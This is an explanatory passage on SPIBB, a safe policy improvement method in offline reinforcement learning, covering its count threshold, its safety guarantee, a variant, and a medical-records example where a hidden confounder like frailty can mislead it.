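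In the earlier example of an expert who took three actions 60, 30 and 10 times, exponential weights raised the third action's probability from 10% to 91% when the critic overrated it. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB leaves it at 10%. The first two actions have enough data, and the second gets the other 90% because it has the higher value. Even a large error in the critic's estimate for the third action has no direct effect on this state's probabilities.

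The method is proven to produce, with high probability, a policy whose average return is at most slightly below the expert's. The threshold has to be high enough to make the estimates reliable but low enough to leave some actions free to change. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) uses a threshold of 10 in its experiments, the best compromise it found.

The rule also preserves an expert's rare mistakes. If the third action were harmful and the critic gave it a low value, SPIBB would still take it 10% of the time. A variant lets a rare action's probability fall but not rise, which would reduce the third action's probability to zero here. The variant seems better for low-risk behaviour and did better in experiments, but only the original has the safety proof.

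Counting is also difficult with detailed medical records because almost every patient's exact state is unique. Someone has to decide which patients are similar enough to count together, and a wrong grouping can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose doctors give lower doses to frail patients, but neither the state nor the reward includes frailty. The record may contain hundreds of examples of both doses, so SPIBB could move frail patients to the higher one.
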